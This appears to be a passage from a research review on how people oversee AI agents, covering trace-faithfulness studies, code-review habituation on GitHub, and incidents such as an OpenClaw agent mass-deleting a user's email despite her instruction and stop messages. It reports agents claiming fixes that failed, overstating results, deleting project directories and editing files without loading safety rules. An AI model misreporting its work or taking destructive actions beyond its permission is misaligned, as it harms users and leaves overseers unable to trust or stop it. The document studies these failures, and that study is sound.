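The inaccurate claims were often based on real work. The 225 tests did pass, and the previous version was healthy. Someone who skimmed the trace for signs of trouble, or watched the tests pass live, would have seen reassuring results. To catch the mistakes, they would have had to ask where the change went or which version the health check covered.

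Some failures are hard to catch either by watching the agent or by reading its record afterwards. One agent, trying to fix an error about missing database tables, added instructions to create them at start-up and reported that the tables would now exist. But the routine meant to run the instructions skipped all of them, because each block began with a comment. The user found out that the fix had failed by restarting the server and getting the same error. A careful programmer might have spotted the problem in the code, but restarting the server took no expertise.

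Traces contain enough information to expose most of the inaccurate claims the researchers identified. FaithDetector, a program that Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra, compares each claim in a report with the trace and looks for the kinds of mistakes listed in the table. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found only 60% when the researchers simply asked it to look for unfaithful claims. A list of common mistakes therefore seems to make a trace much more useful, at least to a machine, though the two methods may have differed in other ways.

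The 87% covers only claims that the traces could settle, because the researchers also used the traces to decide which claims were unfaithful. They began their analysis of challenged claims with 395 and set aside 56 because the records didn't establish what state the work had been in. In those 56 cases, the user had objected and the agent had conceded the point, but the researchers still couldn't reconstruct exactly what had gone wrong.

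### What a record can restore

When the programmer leaves, she loses the chance to intervene. If she sees her agent make a wrong assumption in the second minute, she can correct it in a sentence. If she reads about it two hours later, she may have to throw away everything the agent built on it. And if the agent has emailed a customer or deleted a table, reading about it won't undo that. The record also won't contain what she would have told the agent at the time, just as no log contained the family's place of residence until someone mentioned it.

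She also loses some of her understanding of the job, if the developers who used ParallelPilot judged their own understanding correctly. A summary can give her the facts, but she may have to piece some of them together herself before she understands them well enough to step in.

A full trace can show most of what happened on the screen, including which commands ran, in what order, on which files and with what output. For fast-moving work it may be better than watching, because a reviewer can stop at a line that would have scrolled past. It can also show an assumption the agent made, if the agent wrote it down. A trace is less reliable as a record of things outside the agent. A web page may have changed since the agent read it, which is why screenshots help, and reading a log entry about a shopping basket does not replace opening the basket.

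Participants in the second and third trace studies wanted to know what the agent had not done, such as which sources it hadn't consulted, but the screen never showed this. One said they could check individual facts but not whether the search had been complete. People who approved every action found the missing currency exchange just as hard to see. A forgotten refund case, or any other silent defect caused by an omission, is hard to see for the same reason. The programmer would do better to write down, before the agent starts, what the finished work must do, and to test each item herself afterwards. A checklist that the agent fills in could give her the same false confidence as the green ticks.

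People also can't be sure why an agent made its choices, whether they watch it live or read its trace afterwards. Tang's participants guessed at the reasons while watching. A trace may include the agent's written reasoning, but people easily misread it.

In the third trace study, people spent almost four minutes on each answer and caught 54% of the wrong ones. At that rate, the programmer would need about 13 hours to review her two hundred background runs. If 5% of them had failed, she would find five or six of the ten failures. By the rule that a review should save more time than it takes, four minutes per run would be worthwhile if a missed fault lost her more than about two and a half hours. Judging code is not the same as judging answers from the web, so her own figures could be quite different.

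Nobody in these studies watched an agent for weeks and then worked only from its records, so we don't yet know whether watching makes people better at reading traces. Participants in the first trace study thought experience would help them learn what the agent could do and focus their checking where it was weak.

During her three weeks, the programmer saw the agent's work in each of the sixty runs and could also read its report of that work. By comparing the two, she could have learned what this agent has actually done when it writes "done", which she can't easily learn later. Sixty runs may include too few failures to learn from, but they probably include enough inaccurate reports. If her agent resembled those in SWE-chat, about 22 of its sixty reports contained at least one claim that its own trace didn't support.

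## Reviewers of finished agent code

The programmer can read and test the code instead of relying on the agent's report. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people do this when nothing on the screen indicates that the code is wrong.

The 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, used a coding agent to write six short functions. They could read the requirements, inspect and edit the agent's code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before handing in a function, they had to run automated tests whose contents they couldn't see, and the function had to pass. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functionality.

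The experimenters controlled the agent's initial output. Two of the six functions were correct, two had a defect that the tests missed, and two failed the tests, with a comment explaining what was wrong. Participants completed three tasks, one of each kind, saw how their solutions had done, and then completed three more with the kinds in the same order.

Participants resolved the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. Their success depended heavily on which defect it was:

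| What the function had to do | Silent defect | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Total each member's charges | Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 |
| Merge duplicate class tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different when sorting | 6 of 12 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Kept the request listed first for each member, not the earliest one | 5 of 11 |
| Show each machine's current status | Kept the reading listed first, not the latest one | 4 of 12 |
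| List who attended each class | Left members out of every class after their first | 3 of 12 |
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged classes that were back to back | 1 of 12 |

### A test that finds the missing refund

The billing defect resembles the refund case that the programmer's agent might fail to handle. Suppose a member has approved charges of $60 and $25, a refund of $25 and a cancelled charge of $40. The total should be $60, because the refund offsets the $25 charge and the cancelled charge doesn't count. The faulty function ignores the refund and returns $85.

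Many reasonable checks would miss this defect. The function returns the right total when all charges are approved, and also when one is approved and another is cancelled, because it is right to ignore cancelled charges. But it returns $25 for a $25 charge followed by a $25 refund, when the total should be zero. A participant could also find the defect by reading the code and noticing that it treats refunds like cancellations.

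Three-quarters of participants resolved this defect. The task told them to distinguish approved, refunded and cancelled amounts, which probably helped. The programmer would have no such hint if she had forgotten to mention refunds in her request. The defect in the class times was much harder to catch. If one class runs from nine to ten and another from ten to eleven in the same room, they don't overlap, but the faulty code combined them into one two-hour class. 11 of 12 participants missed this defect, which appears only in examples where one class starts exactly when another ends.

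### Plenty of checking, little of it in the right place

Participants rarely relied on the automated tests alone. In 65 of the 71 tasks they also did some checking of their own. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what people did in each task and where their checking fell short:

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automated tests alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
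| Looked for a plausible fault, but not the one that was there | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Resolved the defect | 28 |

The hardest step was choosing what to check. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 tasks and then resolved it in 26 of them. They resolved it in only two of the other 36 tasks. Some asked the agent to check its own code without telling it what to look for.

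A researcher who counted checks would therefore have rated most of these people as diligent. Counting keystrokes would have been no better, because participants spent 62% of their time not typing in the tasks where they resolved the defect, compared with 43% in the tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading and thinking. They also spent longer on the tasks they got right, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, though some of that time must have gone into fixing the defect.

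Their confidence was not a good guide to whether they had missed a defect either. Participants missed a silent defect 43 times, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people resolved one of their silent defects and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point higher for the one they resolved. They gave these ratings afterwards, so finding a fault may have made them feel they had been thorough. Still, the programmer may learn more by asking whether she checked a run as carefully as usual than by asking how sure she is of the result.

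In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) found the same misplaced confidence among 86 Python programmers. The programmers judged assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result, such as that a list is in order. They accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones, about as many as they would have by tossing a coin. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both correct and incorrect assertions.

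Written explanations didn't improve these judgments. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, programmers were more confident than with no explanation and less accurate than with an exact one. An agent's incomplete summary might similarly make a programmer feel that she understands the agent's code.

### Skill, and experience with agents

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who rated themselves better at Python resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. People who often delegated multi-step tasks to an AI agent were not detectably more thorough or more successful than those who seldom did.

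If this is right, knowledge of programming helps people find faults in finished code, and using agents a lot doesn't give them that knowledge. But the groups were small, with six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The correlation between skill and success was 0.34, and 36 people are too few to rule out an equally strong correlation between experience with agents and success.

Other evidence on skill is less encouraging. With more than twice as many participants, Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that programming experience, knowledge of Python or use of language models predicted who would judge assertions correctly. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a small study of security in AI-assisted programming, only two participants caught security problems that nobody had pointed out to them. The two differed in seniority, and only one had learned to program before AI tools were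 common. Skill may help more when people can write and run their own examples, as Dissanayake's participants could, than when they must judge a dense line of logic.

Participants improved during the experiment, resolving 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing which of their solutions had failed. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they more often checked the right thing and recognised the defect when they saw it. The improvement in recognising and resolving defects remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks.

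Every participant saw their results, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from feedback and how much from practice. Some participants may also have learned about the experiment instead of the agent. One said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect "a trap in the questions". A lack of feedback in ordinary work could explain why experience with agents didn't help. Nobody tells users which silent defects they missed, so they could use an agent for a year and learn little about them.

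### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

Dissanayake and colleagues used the order of the tasks to examine whether a visible failure makes people more careful with the next piece of code. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single success seems to have been enough to end their wariness.

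These counts come from very few people. Twelve participants had the silent defect right after the failure, and each contributed two tasks. Only six had a correct task between the two. Results from the same person tend to be alike, so the researchers ran a test that treated each participant as one unit. It gave a *p*-value of 0.046, just under the usual limit of 0.05.

The paper reports 12 successes in the larger group and 1 in the smaller, but the overall rate it gives elsewhere implies that participants resolved 14 silent defects after a visible failure. The missing success probably belongs to the larger group, because the *p*-value of 0.023 reported for the raw counts matches 13 of 24 and 1 of 11. If it belonged to the smaller group, the same test would give about 0.14, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

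The two groups also worked on partly different tasks. To allow for this, the researchers subtracted each task's overall success rate from every result on that task. For example, 8% of participants resolved the defect in the class times, so resolving it counted as +0.92, while 75% resolved the billing defect, so missing it counted as −0.75. The difference between the groups remained after this adjustment (*p* = 0.020). But only the machine-status and waiting-list tasks appeared in both groups, so for the other four the comparison depends entirely on the adjustment.

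Another reason for doubt is that participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before a round's visible failure. If a failure made people wary and the wariness then faded, their success rate should have fallen back to about 39%, not to 9%. A correct task might have reassured people enough to make them less careful than before, but the low figure could also reflect who the six participants were. Overall, participants did about as well after a visible failure as before one. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, not conclusive.

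If wariness does fade this fast, it fades much sooner than it did on the simulated spacecraft, where students who had seen the aid fail were still wary after five correct diagnoses. The kind of failure may explain the difference. Those students later faced another wrong diagnosis, which they could check in the same way. The visible failures in the programming tasks were crude, such as a billing function that returned nothing. They gave participants a reason to be suspicious but no hint that they should test a refund.

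### Four hundred reviewers on GitHub

Laboratory participants saw only six pieces of an agent's work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied people who reviewed agents' work for up to several months. The work consisted of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that others can review before they are merged into a project's code. Five agents produced them for public projects on GitHub between late December 2024 and July 2025. Reviewers normally see the finished change but not how the agent made it, so they resemble the programmer after she stops watching.

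The researchers selected 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes, for a total of 11,429 reviews. A review can approve a change, request further work or only comment. The share of approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of people's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. The average number of inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

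The 14.5-point difference is between the two extremes. Approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of people's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so and the rest didn't change. Yu and colleagues considered several explanations and think the most likely is habituation, meaning that people approve by reflex after seeing many acceptable changes.

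General leniency can't explain the rise in approval of agents' changes, because approval of human-written changes fell over the same period. For comparison, the researchers collected 11,415 reviews of human-written changes in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' changes less often than people's, in 30.7% of reviews compared with 37.8%. By June, approval of human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, and reviewers approved agents' changes about ten points more often.

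However, this comparison is between months and doesn't track individual reviewers. Only 728 people reviewed both kinds of change, and too few of them had enough reviews for the researchers to compare how each person treated the two. The mix of agents also changed during the year. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) used the same collection in *Comparing AI Coding Agents* and found that only Devin's changes go back to the start of the year, while those from Cursor, OpenAI Codex and GitHub Copilot first appear in May. Projects merged 62% of Devin's changes and 78% of Codex's in their sample, so some of the monthly rise may come from new agents whose work reviewers liked better.

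Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of experience from that of the calendar date. For each of 343 reviewers, they fitted a model that predicted approval from the number of earlier reviews and the date. Approval tended to rise with the number of reviews for 65% of these people, and with the date for only 46%. But the two rise together for someone who reviews at a steady pace, and half of the 400 reviewers had about 17 reviews or fewer, which gives a model little chance of telling the two effects apart.

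The last control was for size. The typical change didn't get shorter over the months, so smaller changes don't explain the rise in approval. But a short change to code that handles refunds can be riskier than a long change to documentation. Pinna and colleagues found that projects merged 82% of documentation changes and 66% of new features. If the share of low-risk changes grew over time, approval could rise even though size stayed the same.

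### Better agents, or reviewers who knew what was safe?

Rising approval would be reasonable if the agents were improving. Yu and colleagues couldn't rule this out because they had no measure of code quality. The results for individual agents give a partial test. Pinna and colleagues found that Devin was the only agent whose share of merged changes rose steadily, from about 60% to 80%, while Copilot's and Codex's shares stayed level. If better agents had caused the rise in approval, it should have risen most among Devin's reviewers. Instead, approval rose by 9.1 points among Copilot's reviewers and by 3.8 among Devin's, and the rise among Devin's could be due to chance.

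Copilot's repeat reviewers approved more often, yet projects didn't merge a larger share of its changes. This may be because the approval rate counts reviews, not changes, and Copilot's changes received almost five reviews each. Suppose a reviewer comments on a change in three separate reviews, then approves it in a fourth. Her approval rate is one in four. If she later learns to put all her comments in one review and then approves, the rate doubles to one in two, although she approves every change in both cases. Yu and colleagues don't report how many of the changes each reviewer approved, which would show whether this explains the difference.

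They regard the fall in comments as their best evidence of habituation, because reviewers who had merely come to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But reviewers mostly write inline comments about things they want to discuss or change, so better code gives them less to write about. Approvals probably also contain fewer comments than other reviews. If approvals contained none and all other reviews averaged 1.4, the overall average would be 1.01 comments per review with 27.9% approvals and 0.81 with 42.4%, close to the observed 1.01 and 0.79. This exaggerates the effect, since some approvals do come with comments, but the fall in comments may largely reflect the rise in approvals.

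Reviewers might also have learned which changes were safe to approve. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) tracked changes after projects merged them. Within 30 days, 3.7% of agents' changes and 2.3% of human-written ones needed a fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes. The data cover the months in which the approval rate for agents' changes overtook the rate for people's, so it is hard to attribute the higher rate to safer code.

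It was also hard to tell which changes would need a fix. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared four features that were visible when a project merged a change, and found almost no overall difference between changes that later needed fixing and those that didn't. Within a project, though, a change with ten times as many commits (the separate saved steps that make up a change) had about six times the odds of needing a fix. An experienced reviewer could have learned to look harder at changes with many commits.

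Some agents do better on another measure of quality, how often projects undo a change within 90 days. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found that projects undid 11.5% of human-written changes, 6.1% of Codex's, 12.5% of Copilot's and 14.5% of Devin's. Reviewers would have had good reason to become more willing to approve Codex's changes, but approval rose by only 1.8 points for Codex, with a wide margin of error, and rose most for Copilot. Reviewers don't seem to have given the most trust to the agent whose changes were undone least often.

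But Codex ranks differently on the two measures of quality. Projects undid its changes least often, yet Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that its changes needed fixes more often than any other agent's. Neither measure counts defects that nobody has found. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, analysed 1,210 bug fixes by agents and concluded that a merge doesn't reliably indicate good code.

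The rise may also have begun as a correction of excessive distrust. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners, and most said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones. That is consistent with January, when reviewers approved agents' changes less often than people's, and they could sensibly have relaxed after seeing some good ones. But correcting excessive distrust doesn't explain why they later approved agents' changes more often than people's.

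### What the follow-up found

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reanalysed the same 11,429 reviews and again found that reviewers became more approving. With each reviewer counted equally, approval rose from 30.5% in the first half of their reviews to 36.6% in the second. This makes a calculation error less likely, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the reviews were the same and two of the three researchers also worked on the earlier analysis.

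Reviewers wrote fewer comments over time, but the comments were as specific as before, although the researchers had expected them to become vaguer too. There was no reliable decline in the variety of words, the information content, the amount of technical detail or the share of comments that suggested an action. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the first tenth of people's reviews and 17.5 in the last.

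The researchers had also expected the wording of comments to decline before approval rose, but changes in approval tended to come first and helped predict later changes in technical detail. A project that waited for comments to become vague would therefore get no early warning. Each reviewer's comments drifted away from their earlier ones, but in different directions for different people, and a change of style needn't mean less care. Approval of human-written changes showed no clear trend in this analysis, whereas the first paper had described a decline. Both results are still evidence against reviewers becoming more lenient in general.

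### Projects that began to check more

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend in the histories of 2,860 public projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes these projects merged had no human review. By February 2026, the share was about 12%, close to the 14% for human-written changes.

Both trends can be real because they concern different decisions. Agarwal and colleagues asked whether anybody reviewed a change, while Yu and colleagues asked how reviews turned out. Projects could have started reviewing more changes while individual reviewers became quicker to approve them. Someone who became so complacent that they stopped reviewing altogether would disappear from Yu and colleagues' data.

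Whether projects skipped review also depended on the type of change. Among those that merged some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went in unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. This looks like a sensible choice based on risk, but it makes an agent's change more likely to escape review if it weakens a test to make it pass.

Much of the reviewing wasn't independent. In the average project, 40.1% of agents' changes were examined only by the developer who had asked for them. For human-written changes, the author was the only person involved in 21.5%. Whether the developer is reviewing her own work depends on whether the agent counts as the author or as her tool. The programmer is in this position whenever she reviews a background run, and she is likely to overlook a refund case that she forgot to ask for.

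None of these studies shows whether experienced reviewers let more faults through. A study could test this by comparing how often the changes each reviewer approved early and late needed a fix afterwards. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues have already linked fixes to changes in the collection that Yu and colleagues used. If late approvals needed fixes no more often than early ones, the reviewers' growing trust would look justified, at least for faults that somebody eventually found.

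## Public incidents in which users lost control of an agent they trusted

Reviewers on GitHub can reject an agent's change before it reaches a project, but an agent that tidies someone's email may act without any such check. One such agent had worked well for weeks for Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, before it began clearing out her mailbox in February 2026.

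The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Yue's copy ran on a Mac mini, and she gave it orders from her phone.

### From a test mailbox to a real one

Yue had tried the agent on what she called her toy inbox. In posts quoted by Landymore in *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, she said it worked there for weeks and "gained" her trust on unimportant email. She then told it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". Willison quotes her as saying this had been working well on the toy inbox.

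The real mailbox was much bigger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, including the user's messages, the agent's own steps and every email it reads. When the space runs out, OpenClaw replaces the older part of the conversation with a short summary, which is called compaction. Yue concluded that her instruction had been lost in the summary, and the agent carried on without it.

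At 6:00 p.m., according to the timestamps in her screenshot, Yue asked the agent what it was doing. It was running commands to trash every email older than February 15 that wasn't on its keep list. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but it kept going. She ran to the Mac mini. In a later message to the agent, quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, she said she had "killed all the processes on the host".

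Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted the entire inbox. The agent wrote that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. People can usually recover email from the trash, so the lasting loss may have been small. All these accounts rely on Yue's posts and screenshots, so having several of them adds little evidence. PC Gamer raised the possibility that none of it was real.

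### Why the messages didn't stop it

OpenClaw's code offers some support for her story. The code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* includes the old list of words that halted the agent: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. Each worked only when it was the whole message, so "STOP OPENCLAW" did not stop the agent. The release notes for version 2026.2.24 list that phrase and "do not do that" among the new stop commands (OpenClaw, 2026). The code change also added "stop don't do anything".

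Yue saw the agent's commands live on her phone and objected within minutes, which probably saved part of her mailbox, but she couldn't stop the agent from where she was.

Yue's explanation that compaction caused the trouble is less certain. When she asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it. If that was true, the instruction had not been lost. But her question repeated the instruction, and a language model can easily agree with something it has just read. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old email from other accounts when she added this one. This fits her explanation, because a summary that kept the archiving job but dropped the exception for the new mailbox would have produced what she saw.

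### What the trial had taught her

Yue called it a rookie mistake and said she had become overconfident. Her estimate of the agent's reliability may still have been right for the toy inbox. Suppose the agent can handle 400 emails before compaction and the toy inbox holds 50. It could follow the instruction in every trial run, then lose it the first time it runs on a mailbox of 10,000. Six hundred clean runs would put the upper limit on its failure rate at 0.5%, but only for small mailboxes. A single run on a copy of the real mailbox would have been a better test than any number of further runs on the toy inbox.

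She also couldn't learn from the trial where the agent would fail, because the toy inbox apparently never triggered compaction. The agent ran well for weeks, so she probably had no reason to practise stopping it.

Yue's habit of checking carried over, since she again told the agent to wait for her approval. But she relied on the agent to stop and ask. Claude Code's software enforces its approval prompts, whereas Yue's safeguard was an instruction that worked only if it stayed in the model's context and the model followed it. While an agent is behaving well, it stops and asks under either arrangement, so a user could watch for months without learning which one she has.

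### Thirty breakdowns with coding agents

Users of coding agents experience the same confusion. For *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) searched the public pages where people report problems with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The broader of two searches returned 1,161 reports. A script ranked them by whether they mentioned a consequential action, an expectation of control, and an attempt to step in or recover. Yan read the 90 highest-ranked new reports and 16 from an earlier search, and reconstructed 30 episodes in detail.

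| What went wrong | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A control worked as built, but the user couldn't see what it covered | 17 | Safety rules loaded only when the agent opened files with one particular tool |
| The user treated a written instruction as if the software enforced it | 5 | A user asked to see a list before any deletion, and the agent deleted thousands of current notes |
| The user didn't know the agent or tool could do something | 5 | A user's sign-in email address ended up in the records of saved code changes |
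| A control that the user understood correctly failed | 3 | The agent deleted a branch, a separate line of work on the code, despite an active rule against it |

Yue's case would belong in the second row. The user who lost the notes had also asked the agent to show its choices first, but the request had no punctuation and was easy to misread.

The example in the first row is especially relevant to people who stop watching. A Claude Code user kept safety rules in a project's subfolders. Auto mode told the agent to prefer shell commands for reading and writing files, but the rules loaded only through the dedicated file-reading tool. The agent edited files without loading the rules and corrupted one. The corrupted file reached the backups before the user noticed days later. A programmer could watch such rules work in Manual mode, then lose them when she switches to automatic approval if the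 agent starts opening files differently.

Yan traced the user's expectation to the agent's past behaviour in only one of the 30 episodes. Past behaviour could have misled people in other episodes too, because someone reporting a fault has good reason to cite the documentation or a setting rather than say they had got used to the agent. For example, one agent put things in the trash, from which they could be restored, but later in the same session it failed to move some folders and then permanently deleted five project directories. Anyone who had watched the earlier step would have expected it to be careful again.

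### Getting control back

In nine episodes, users noticed the problem while the agent was acting; in five, they noticed afterwards but before further effects; and in 16, they noticed only after damage had occurred. Nobody noticed before the action began, but this was almost inevitable because Yan included only episodes in which an action, or a change in the agent's state, had real consequences. A case in which a user spotted a bad command in an approval prompt and refused it would not have qualified.

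Of the 22 attempts to intervene whose outcome is known, only six fully contained the problem, while eight partly contained it and eight failed. One Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making edits nobody had asked for. The agent stopped editing, but then ran a command to undo its changes without checking whether this would also destroy unsaved work. The programmer might therefore do better to tell her agent to stop and leave everything as it is, or to end the process herself.

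To recover, users sometimes also had to work out what had happened. After an unexpected shutdown, a Codex user resumed a session and finished the job. Two restarts later, the newer conversation had disappeared and an older checkpoint appeared with a button to continue. The user didn't press it, because repeating a step could have repeated its effects. In the corrupted-file case, restoring the backup also restored the corruption.

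In the reports that describe what users did next, they mostly turned to safeguards they could inspect. One added an automatic check on every file a helper agent wrote, and others moved their rules to where the agent would always load them. OpenClaw's remedy for Yue was weaker. The agent saved a rule in its memory file to show the plan and get approval before acting. Tom's Hardware explains that this file's contents survive compaction, which would fix the problem she identified, but the rule is still text that the model has to obey.

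### What reports of trouble leave out

These incidents can't show how often people lose control of agents, because nobody knows how many jobs agents were given in total. People also have less reason to report an agent that they stopped in time, so interventions may succeed more often than six times in 22. The reports also omit silent defects that nobody has found.

It is also uncertain how common each kind of breakdown is. Yan read the best-documented reports first and left 510 promising ones unread. The last batch of 30 still contained five new groups of technical faults, so more reading would probably have found others. One person made all the final classifications, with an AI assistant suggesting categories, and nobody repeated the work to check it. The 17 episodes with unclear controls and three with broken ones show that both problems happen, but not that unclear controls are nearly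 six times as common among users in general.

Yue's case became famous partly because of her job. Her post had close to 10 million views by early March, according to *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026). Goldman contrasts her experience with a viral success story, a post in which the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis wrote that his agent did eight hours of work while he slept. The programmer can't tell from either post what to expect from her own agent.

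There is also no comparison group. To test whether a successful trial makes people careless, a researcher would need to compare users who had a successful trial with users who started on the real mailbox. The second group might have written the same instruction and lost it in the same way.

### Students who wanted the agent to ask

Less experienced users might have been more cautious than Yue. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students do five tasks with OpenClaw, which none of them had used before. After each task, the students answered several questions on a scale from 1 to 5, including how well the agent had done, how much they trusted it, and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

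| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which files to submit for an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students were most wary about the email, which nobody could take back and another person would see. They were less wary about the assignment, although it had higher stakes. For that task, the agent only identified the right file, and the student could check its answer before submitting anything. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that high stakes alone don't make people withdraw their trust.

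The email task, however, was the only one in which the agent contacted someone, so the study can't separate the effect of an action being irreversible from the effect of other people seeing it. The students also thought the agent had done this task worst, which could explain some of the lost trust but is less likely to explain why they wanted so much more control. All 20 objected that the agent had sent the email without checking with them. One of them had told it to send the email once written, but still thought "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions".

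Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret": regret that an agent did something the user would not have authorised, even if the agent did it well. The students gave their ratings after the email was sent, so the results show what they objected to but not whether they would have foreseen and prevented the problem.

### Whether that caution would have saved the mailbox

Yue had foreseen the risk and told the agent to ask before it deleted anything, which is what the students wanted for the email. If she had been more cautious in this way, she would have written the same instruction, perhaps in stronger words, and compaction could have removed that too.

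The students' rule of thumb might have made her less careful. Moving messages to the trash in her own mailbox is invisible to other people and usually reversible, like the tasks on which the students gave the agent more freedom. But none of those tasks involved deleting anything, so we don't know how the students would have rated it. A user who bases her trust on the type of action could also overlook the number of actions, because a single deletion may seem harmless even when hundreds in a few minutes would not.

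Caution would have helped if it had changed what the agent was able to do. Yue wanted only suggestions, which an agent can make with permission to read email but not to move or delete it. With that access, the agent could have forgotten her instruction without doing harm. An approval prompt enforced by the software might also have worked. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command shown in a prompt, but Yue would probably have refused the mass deletion, since she objected to it within minutes of asking what was going on.

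The programmer can make similar arrangements before she leaves her agent alone. If a job only requires reading customers' orders, she can give the agent a database login that can't change them. In her first week, she can also interrupt a harmless run from both her phone and her keyboard to check that the agent stops.
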